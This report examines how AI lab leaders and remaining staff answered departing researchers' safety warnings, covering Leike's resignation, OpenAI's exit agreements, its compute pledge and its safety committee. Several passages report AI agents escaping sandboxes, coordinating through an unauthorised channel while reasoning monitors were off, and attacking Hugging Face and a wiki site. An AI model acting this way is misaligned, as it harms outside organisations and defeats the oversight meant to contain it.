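# How AI lab staff and leaders who stayed have answered warnings about safety preparation

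## What the two sides are arguing about and what each can say

Since 2024, several researchers and policy staff have left OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable AI systems, and said publicly that their former employer is not preparing adequately for what it is trying to build. Colleagues and leaders who stayed have answered them. The exchanges began in earnest in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned, and were still going on in November 2026.

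OpenAI and Anthropic both train large AI models and sell access to them, as ChatGPT and Claude respectively. Both expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

Preparing for such systems takes several kinds of work, and readiness means having all of it in place before a given level of capability arrives. Alignment researchers look for ways to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Testers check new models for dangerous abilities, security staff guard trained models against theft, and other staff monitor what models do once they are running. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) are the companies' written policies for deciding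 which safeguards a model needs and when to stop. Some of the preparation is political. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team in 2024, told a California jury that her team was particularly worried about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capability, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

Outsiders usually can't see how much computing power ("compute") a safety team received, what the tests found or which objections managers overruled. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, complained that the companies had only weak duties to share such information with governments and none to share it with the public (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Regulators have since pressed harder for disclosure, but companies still control much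 of the timing. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed the incident only after independent researchers had revealed it.

### Four replies and how to test them

Those who stayed have mostly given one of four answers, and each calls for different evidence.

Some say that safety resources grew. In principle this is easy to check by counting people, chips and money, but the answer can depend on whether one looks at the total or at its size relative to other spending. If a company doubles its safety staff while its spending on new models rises tenfold, its leaders can truthfully say that safety work grew, and a critic can truthfully say that it shrank to a fifth of its former size relative to that spending. Yearly figures showing growth under a fixed definition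 of safety work would support the claim. A file of refused requests for compute would undermine it, as would evidence that the total rose because somebody had relabelled ordinary product work as safety work.

Others say that the critic misdescribes what happens inside the company. They may say that the company closed the team but its members continued the work elsewhere, or that the test took place and the critic never heard of it. Dated records or an outside assessor with real access can settle such a dispute, which otherwise tends to go unresolved. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, helped to organise the 2024 open letter, his only specific charge in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time, as Platformer's *What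 aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted, but a dated approval form would have been better evidence than either statement.

A third group answers that nobody can judge readiness yet, because nobody knows what the systems will be like. They think a company learns what it needs by releasing successive models and fixing what goes wrong, a practice called iterative deployment. This reply is stronger if the problems people predict in the abstract keep turning out to be the wrong ones, and if fixes for one model carry over to the next. It is weaker when preparations take a long time. If a security upgrade takes two years and a company's leaders expect AGI in one, they can already tell that they will be late. A leader who says readiness is unknowable also cannot consistently assure the public that the company is on track.

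Some employees accept the warning but stay because they think they do more good inside. They may agree with the people giving the warning on every fact about the company, but disagree about what it would do if they left. Releases that insiders delayed or tests that they added would be evidence for staying, while a long record of objections that changed nothing would be evidence against it. The case for staying also depends on having a job where they can do that good. When OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, it offered her the chance to find another post there, but she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do.

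### What each side's testimony is worth

Former employees have inside knowledge of a company only up to the day they leave. Campbell left OpenAI around the end of 2024, and in May 2026 Elon Musk's lawyers called her to testify in his lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She said she had watched OpenAI turn from research towards commercial products, and that without work like her team's "it would be difficult to achieve the mission". Under cross-examination, she was asked about the enormous amounts of compute that AI development requires, which OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed that compute but said the mission did not necessarily need it. On this account, the questioning left her description of events undisputed and challenged her judgement about whether commerce serves the mission, which no internal record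 could settle.

Accounts based on memory can also get dates wrong. In The Mendocino Voice's account, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband her team and the Superalignment team, Leike's old group. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) had already reported in May that Leike's team no longer existed. Either the witness or the reporter conflated two events. The error is small and doesn't affect her main point, but these disputes depend on questions like exactly when the team closed.

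People who leave may also have a grievance or work for a competitor. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was working at Anthropic when he accused Altman of lying to staff. But some who left were willing to lose a lot of money to speak freely. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers and expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. That makes it hard to believe he was posing, though it doesn't make his forecasts right.

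Staff who stayed have more recent knowledge of the company than those who left. But they also draw a salary, hold shares whose price depends on the company's success, are fond of their colleagues and owe the company confidentiality. The people most alarmed by a company are also the most likely to have left, so a poll of current staff will show less alarm than a poll of current and former staff together. Four of the people who signed the 2024 open letter were working at OpenAI at the time, and all four withheld their names. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, signed openly, so at least some employees can criticise publicly while staying.

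Worried employees have limited legal protection. Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not those who go to the press or a private safety organisation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the week Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it", Piper wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

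Vested equity is pay in the form of shares that an employee has already earned. Much of an OpenAI employee's pay took this form, and a long-serving employee might hold millions of dollars of it. The company was therefore offering leavers only what they already owned in return for their silence. Unvested equity, which comes up in the case of Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, is a grant that the employee has yet to earn and normally forfeits by leaving.

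Altman apologised on X the next day, 18 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in any document. He also wrote that he "did not know" about the threat to people's equity and should have. A few days later, Gizmodo compared that statement with a second batch of leaked documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days or lose their equity units. Altman had signed documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. Some departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign. When one of them hired a lawyer and held out, the company instead threatened to exclude him from tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash.

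A signature does not prove that Altman had read the clause. But Markov wrote in a court declaration, reported by Fortune (2025), that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in company practices. The point that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is weaker than it sounds, because everyone before Kokotajlo had apparently signed, so OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat.

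On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff in writing that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

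Doubts remained about what the release covered. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that in July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the complaint went beyond the issue of public criticism and accused the company of blocking staff from taking safety concerns to federal regulators. In a letter the same month, a group of U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI would also drop other penalties, such as keeping critics out of share sales. The company repeated in reply that it would not cancel vested equity. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for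 copies of the revised agreements.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, though it never tied them to vested equity. A co-founder announced that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns.

The weight of a statement depends on who makes it. An official statement, like OpenAI's message of 23 May, commits the company, and former staff can quote it back later. A leader's post is less binding. In his apology, Altman invited worried former staff to contact him individually, whereas the company's message five days later released most of them without their having to ask. An employee's personal view commits nobody else. It may be the frankest of the three, or it may be a guess about a part of the company where the employee has never worked.

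### How to read silence

Until May 2024 an outsider could reason that if OpenAI were careless, more of its former staff would say so. The non-disparagement agreements undermine that inference, because silence is evidence of contentment only to the extent that a worried person would have spoken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of contented leavers and 50 percent of worried leavers publish no criticism. Contented leavers are then nearly twice as likely to stay silent as worried ones. If a contract raises the second figure to 90 percent, they are only about 1.06 times as likely, and an outsider learns almost nothing from silence.

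Outsiders also could not know whose silence to discount, because the non-disparagement agreement was itself secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that people who are free to speak should say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. By the post's count, the former employees who had not confirmed they were free to speak included at least twelve working on AI policy and six working on safety evaluations. Outsiders rely on people in these roles for independent judgement.

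Piper thought the worry about unreleased staff was overdone. Replying under the post, she wrote that she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released, except people with mutual agreements. One of those people was Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, who said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. He may well have meant it, but readers cannot check. Other former staff said the situation was confusing. One, who had left when OpenAI was still a non-profit, was released from the duty not to criticise the company but not, as far as they could tell, from the duty to keep the agreement secret. They wrote to the company for permission before mentioning it.

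In a comment in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the non-disparagement agreement doubted that it had changed much. This person worked at METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier AI models, and reasoned that ordinary confidentiality already covers what employees see inside the company, so the agreement only adds a ban on criticism based on public information. The commenter thought confidentiality mattered more, as did researchers' wish to look neutral and the companies' informal power (they can collaborate less, or make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there). If that is right, the releases of 2024 removed the most scandalous restraint on criticism but left the strongest ones in place. Silence since then is somewhat better evidence of contentment than it was before, but still not good evidence.

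Non-disparagement clauses have not disappeared from the industry. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London were protesting against one that many of them had signed as a condition of being hired, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion of it. Google said that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and that new recruits now get different contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). That response does not address current employees on older contracts. One of them said that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

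## Altman and Brockman's reply to Jan Leike in May 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. OpenAI had formed the team ten months earlier to work out how to control superintelligence. Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, posted a warm farewell, while Leike wrote only "I resigned". On 17 May Leike published a thread explaining why, and Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered it the next day.

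### Leike's thread

The blogger thezvi reprinted Leike's thread in full in *OpenAI*. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He did not describe the arguments, but he wrote that much more of the company's "bandwidth" should go to getting ready for the next generations of models. He listed security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (how well a model holds up when someone tries to trick it), alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. OpenAI had separate heads for several of these, so he was asking for more than a bigger budget for his own team.

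Leike wrote that these problems are hard to get right and added, "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there."

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, was at times short of compute, and found its research harder and harder to do. Five people who knew the team's work backed up this account to Fortune (2024). His broader accusation, which made the headlines, was that OpenAI had for years let its safety culture and procedures come second to "shiny products".

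Leike did not identify any rushed release, skipped test or refused request, and he never mentioned Altman. Readers outside the company had to take his word for most of what he said, though he had been an OpenAI executive until the day before.

Leike ended by telling the people who were staying that OpenAI had to become a "safety-first AGI company" and that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon quoted that last post and wrote, "i don't endorse the rest of this thread but yeah". *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Carroll Wainwright, then a researcher at the company, had already written of Leike that "no one pushed harder than he did to make AGI safe and beneficial".

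### Sutskever's farewell

Sutskever also called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". He was confident that the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Mira Murati (the chief technology officer) and his own successor, Jakub Pachocki. He was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. Hetzner took this to suggest that Sutskever was not leaving over safety.

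Sutskever's later testimony makes his farewell hard to rely on as evidence against Leike, even though he had led the same team and presumably knew much the same facts. In May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He did this before November 2023, when he and other directors voted to remove Altman. He soon regretted the vote and backed Altman's return. He also testified that Altman's conduct did not help with "any grand goal", including safe AGI, the radio station 97.9 WEVE reported. He described the Superalignment team as doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He was not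 simply helping Musk, since he also testified that Musk had never negotiated any special promises when funding OpenAI.

Sutskever's farewell didn't explain his optimism, so his reputation is the only thing in it that counts against Leike's complaints. He may have regained his confidence in Altman during the six months before he left, but OpenAI was still asking people who left to promise not to criticise it, and a departing founder has ordinary reasons to be gracious.

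### What Altman and Brockman wrote

Altman first answered with a short post conceding that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do" and saying that OpenAI was committed to doing it. He promised a longer post within days. The short post conceded less than it seems to, because anyone with unfinished safety research could agree that a lot remains to be done, whereas Leike had said that OpenAI was not on course to do it.

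The longer post, signed by both men, appeared under Brockman's name on 18 May. In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they began by thanking Leike and said they wanted to explain their overall strategy in light of the questions his departure had raised.

Altman and Brockman made three points. First, they said OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, called for international governance of it before that was popular, and helped pioneer ways of testing AI systems for catastrophic risks. Second, they said the company had been laying the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely. They gave the example of GPT-4, saying that it had taken a great deal of safety work to release and that OpenAI had since kept improving the model's behaviour and its monitoring for abuse. Third, they wrote that "the future is going to be harder than the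 past" and that safety work would have to keep increasing to match the stakes of each new model. They said OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023 to make this more systematic.

Altman and Brockman expected people to move from chatting with a single model to using systems of several models and tools that act on their behalf. They said making these systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't fully check. They did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They added that "there's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI" and that empirical understanding could help, which is an argument for iterative deployment.

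### Which accusations got an answer

| What Leike wrote | The closest passage in the reply | Did it answer him? |
|---|---|---|
| He and OpenAI's leaders disagreed over core priorities | None | No |
| Much more effort should go into preparing for the next models | Safety work must rise with the stakes, and the Preparedness Framework helps | In part, with no amount or date |
| OpenAI is not on course to solve these problems | Much foundational work remains, and releases can wait for it | In part, with no view on whether OpenAI is on course |
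| His team ran short of compute and its research got harder | Safety research will continue on different timescales | No |
| Safety culture came second to products | GPT-4 took a lot of safety work, and release dates may slip | Indirectly |

Altman and Brockman did not deny anything Leike had said. If OpenAI had records showing that the Superalignment team got the compute it asked for, the day after his thread was a good time to say so. But executives have other reasons to avoid a public argument with a popular colleague who has just left, so their silence does not amount to an admission.

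Thezvi could not see how the post contained new information or addressed the concerns, and that criticism is mostly fair. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* treated the sentence about release timelines as the answer to the charge of rushing products to market. That sentence is the only commitment in the post that could cost OpenAI money, but Altman and Brockman did not say what the safety bar was or who would decide whether a model had met it.

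The most important omission from the reply is the disagreement over priorities, because Leike gave it as his reason for leaving. Altman came closer to addressing it two years later, when he told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were out of step with much of the "traditional AI-safety stuff", according to Tech Brew. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". If he already thought this in 2024, Leike was right that the two sides wanted different things, and figures for compute or staff would not have settled which side was right.

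### Whether GPT-4 is evidence about stronger systems

Altman and Brockman cited only one past release, GPT-4. Some of what OpenAI learned from it carries over to later models. Staff got practice at testing a model before release and spotting users who abuse it afterwards.

But GPT-4 was probably too weak to cause a catastrophe however carelessly OpenAI handled it, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the company was careful. Altman and Brockman partly conceded this when they wrote that the future would be harder and that problems such as scalable oversight still needed solutions.

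OpenAI's record of following its own procedures with early models is better evidence, because habits can last while the models change. Rosie Campbell made this argument in her testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Discussing an early model and OpenAI's internal review body, the Deployment Safety Board, she said the model had not presented a huge risk but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. That answer compares OpenAI with a competitor, whereas Leike's standard was what the coming systems would require.

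The worst failure known so far involved models that OpenAI had not released. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a critical review of the company's governance, described how agents being tested escaped their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It has acknowledged that it was not running the monitors that read its models' written reasoning on those evaluations.

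OpenAI had improved its monitoring of customers for abuse since GPT-4, but that monitoring could not have caught this incident because no customer was involved. Security and monitoring were both on Leike's list. The incident shows that a company can get steadily better at releasing products while leaving a serious gap in how it handles models before release. A single incident two years later does not prove his forecast, however, and models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, starting with sandboxes during research.

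### The Safety and Security Committee

Ten days after the reply, OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards, and could then only make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led the committee with Altman and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees also sat on it: Pachocki and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, including Altman, its chief executive. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that Altman's role could draw scrutiny given what Leike had said. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June.

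OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) explained that the board had rebuilt the committee that September. Altman, Taylor and the employees left it. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. OpenAI called the new committee independent, although its members were still OpenAI directors. Along with the full board, it could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, which gave a named group the power to hold Altman and Brockman to what they had written about release timelines.

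OpenAI also adopted the recommendations from the 90-day review. The most specific ones concerned security, such as adding staff for round-the-clock operations and separating information more tightly within the company. Otherwise, the company promised to "look for more ways" to share its safety work and to "explore more opportunities" for independent testing. It did not say how much compute or staff time alignment research should get, which was central to Leike's complaint.

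The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* lists conditions set by Delaware's attorney general. The committee would belong to the nonprofit and could halt even a release permitted under the applicable risk thresholds. Kolter would stay off the corporation's board but could attend its meetings. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

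The committee's job had also grown. Kolter said that it dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and Fortune (2025) gave examples ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Leike had worked on preparing for AI much smarter than people, which was now one of many concerns for the committee's four part-time directors.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. This is the best evidence that Altman and Brockman meant what they wrote about release timelines. It would be stronger if the public knew which models were involved, how long they were delayed, and why.

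Later that year, OpenAI also paused part of its training and testing as a model called Astra approached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September, Altman told the United Nations that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The public does not know what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. People inside OpenAI still appealed to it. After the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and two other bodies.

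By then the committee had a new member, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who shared Leike's central worry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He said he had joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular.

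## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power

Leike's complaint that his team ran short of compute should be the easiest to check, because OpenAI had promised an amount. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post that launched the team on 5 July, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

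In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over four years. People have often left out one of these terms when repeating it. The pledge doesn't cover compute OpenAI bought later, and the four years end in July 2027. OpenAI distinguished this work from its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation and bias.

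OpenAI was less clear about who would get the compute. At the top of the post, it announced the new team and the 20 percent together as one "effort". Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute".

Leike explained the terms in two interviews that summer. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked him why OpenAI had chosen 20 percent. Leike answered that the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that people would have doubted a much larger one because the company also needed compute to train new models. By "secured" compute he meant everything OpenAI could already use or had ordered. He did not promise that OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it bought more. He said his team might need much less than the pledge or might have to ask for more.

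Leike told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the pledged compute was "compute that's allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". Another team might use most of it to scale up a method his researchers had developed. That makes sense given that his team then had about 20 people.

Wiblin introduced the episode by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources, without saying what total that percentage was based on. A listener asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in more capable models much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike thought this was the wrong comparison. He preferred to compare the pledge with other spending on alignment, and said it was far more than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had been investing in it.

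Leike wanted so much compute because his team hoped to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale. In 2023 he didn't think any existing method was ready for that, so OpenAI could reasonably have used little of the pledged compute at first and much more later.

### The refused requests

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, that by May 2024 the team had been asking for compute and not getting it. Kahn relied on about half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team's work and feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

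OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget it revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra compute, which the company called "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

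The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas, so the team already had a use for more.

Most of the sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after the fight over Altman's job in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. But one said the team had been short from the start. If that person is right, OpenAI's leaders were neglecting the pledge even in its first months, and the failed attempt to remove Altman only partly explains the shortage.

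These people were well placed to know how much compute the team had requested and received, but less so to know how much other teams were using for superintelligence alignment. Most research teams also want more compute than they have. However, Leike made the same complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not dispute the refusals when it later restated the pledge.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 percent, so the refusals do not prove that it broke its promise. The company could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

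### How OpenAI restated the pledge

On 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the commitment and, if so, what steps it was taking, or if not, what percentage it was spending. Altman posted on X on 1 August that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* reproduced the post. At about the same time, OpenAI replied to the senators that it continued to uphold the commitment, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not just to one team.

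| Version | Share | Base | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by then | Four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | None given | Research on AI safety |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | None given | Safety efforts across the company |
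| OpenAI's reply to the senators, summer 2024 | At least 20% | Compute it had secured | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it never promised the computing power to a single team. It wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike said much the same within weeks.

The change of purpose is more serious because "AI safety" can include catching people who abuse ChatGPT, which OpenAI had treated as separate work in 2023. If that work counts toward the pledge, OpenAI could reach 20 percent without devoting any more computing power to superintelligence. The senators made this easier by using the broader phrase in their question.

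OpenAI could have answered Kahn's sources by naming the other teams that worked on superintelligence alignment and saying how much compute they had. In the part of its reply to the senators about the pledge, OpenAI did not give that figure or describe any of the steps they had asked about. If it was on course to use a fifth of its secured compute for alignment, it is hard to see why it kept turning down requests for compute from the team it had called its chief bet.

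### An invented example

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes a pledge like OpenAI's, then 200, 400 and 800 units in the next three years. A fifth of its original compute is 20 units. The table shows how much compute it would owe to alignment each year under different readings of the pledge, with the share of that year's total in brackets.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
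|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| A fifth of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) |

A fifth of each year's total would come to 300 units over the four years, fifteen times as much as a total of 20 units. OpenAI's wording rules out this reading, the most generous one, because the company fixed the base for the 20 percent in July 2023.

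Of the remaining readings, 20 units every year seems the most natural. Chips last for years, so a company that sets aside a fifth of them for four years would normally let researchers use them throughout. But the wording also allows a total of 20 units. Under that reading, a company that left most of the use to the end could keep its promise without giving alignment much more than 2 percent of its compute in any year.

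Suppose that in the second year the company uses 10 units for superintelligence alignment and 15 for catching abusive customers and testing current products. Its chief executive says that safety work gets 25 units, more than the 20 the company promised. A researcher who has just resigned says that alignment gets 10 units, which is half of what the company promised and only 5 percent of its compute. Both have their figures right, but they disagree about which work counts toward the promise.

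OpenAI has grown even faster than this imaginary company. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that its compute, measured by electrical power, was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 40 megawatts, which is about 7 percent of the 2024 total and 2 percent of the 2025 total. The pledge may have been for more than that, since it also counted chips on order. If those orders covered everything OpenAI was running in 2024, a fifth would be 120 megawatts, or about 6 percent of the 2025 total.

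Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks industry trends, took this into account and estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a fifth of the company's 2023 compute would be just over 1 percent of its total two years later.

A percentage therefore means little without a date and the total it is measured against. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The team existed only from July 2023 to May 2024, when a fifth of the original compute was still a much larger part of OpenAI's total than in 2025. In those months, 1 to 2 percent of the total was far below 20 percent of the original compute, and probably below 5 percent of it unless the total had already grown several times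 over. By 2025, the same share could have been enough to keep the promise. If the reported figure counts chips and not the work they can do, the old hardware makes the shortfall worse.

The New Yorker's figure nonetheless roughly matches what Kahn's source imagined for the early years of the pledge, with OpenAI providing most of the computing power near the end. On that reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the rest, and nobody outside the company can yet prove that it won't.

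### Which records would settle it

OpenAI probably has most of the records an audit would need, since it budgeted compute every quarter. An auditor would start with a list of the chips the company was running on 5 July 2023 and the purchase orders already placed. Using quarterly budgets and usage logs, broken down by project and type of chip, the auditor could work out how much compute went to superintelligence alignment, whichever team did the work. The flex requests, with the reasons for each refusal, would show whether leaders doubted that the research was ready or wanted the chips for something else.

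A 2023 memo on how to count the 20 percent would be even more useful, because OpenAI's leaders would have written it before anyone accused them of breaking the pledge. If there was no such memo, they announced the figure without deciding how to count it.

Leike told Filan that if the team missed its four-year research goal, "we have to tell the public". But OpenAI did not promise in the announcement to report how it used the compute.

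Outside assessors might be able to check how OpenAI has divided its compute since 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are evaluating the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. Tracing compute would be a different job, but an embedded evaluator could do it and publish only the yearly shares, without revealing individual projects.

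Friar's figures give OpenAI's total compute. To calculate alignment's share, an outsider would also need the amount used for alignment, which OpenAI does not seem to have published.

The closest current figure from a developer seems to be one that OpenAI gave in August 2026, which is coincidentally also 20 percent. The company said that its new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). This percentage is relative to the covered work, not to OpenAI's total compute. If the system covered work that used a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would use an amount equal to about 2 percent of the total. The system also monitors OpenAI's current models. This would count as safety work under the company's 2024 statements, but it is much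 less clear that it would count as the work on aligning superintelligence that OpenAI promised in 2023.

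## OpenAI's answers to claims of rushed testing and weak security

In 2024 and 2025, current and former OpenAI staff made several accusations about matters such as whether a review took place or how many days a test lasted. These should be easier to settle than disputes over how to count a fifth of a company's compute.

### The Right to Warn letter

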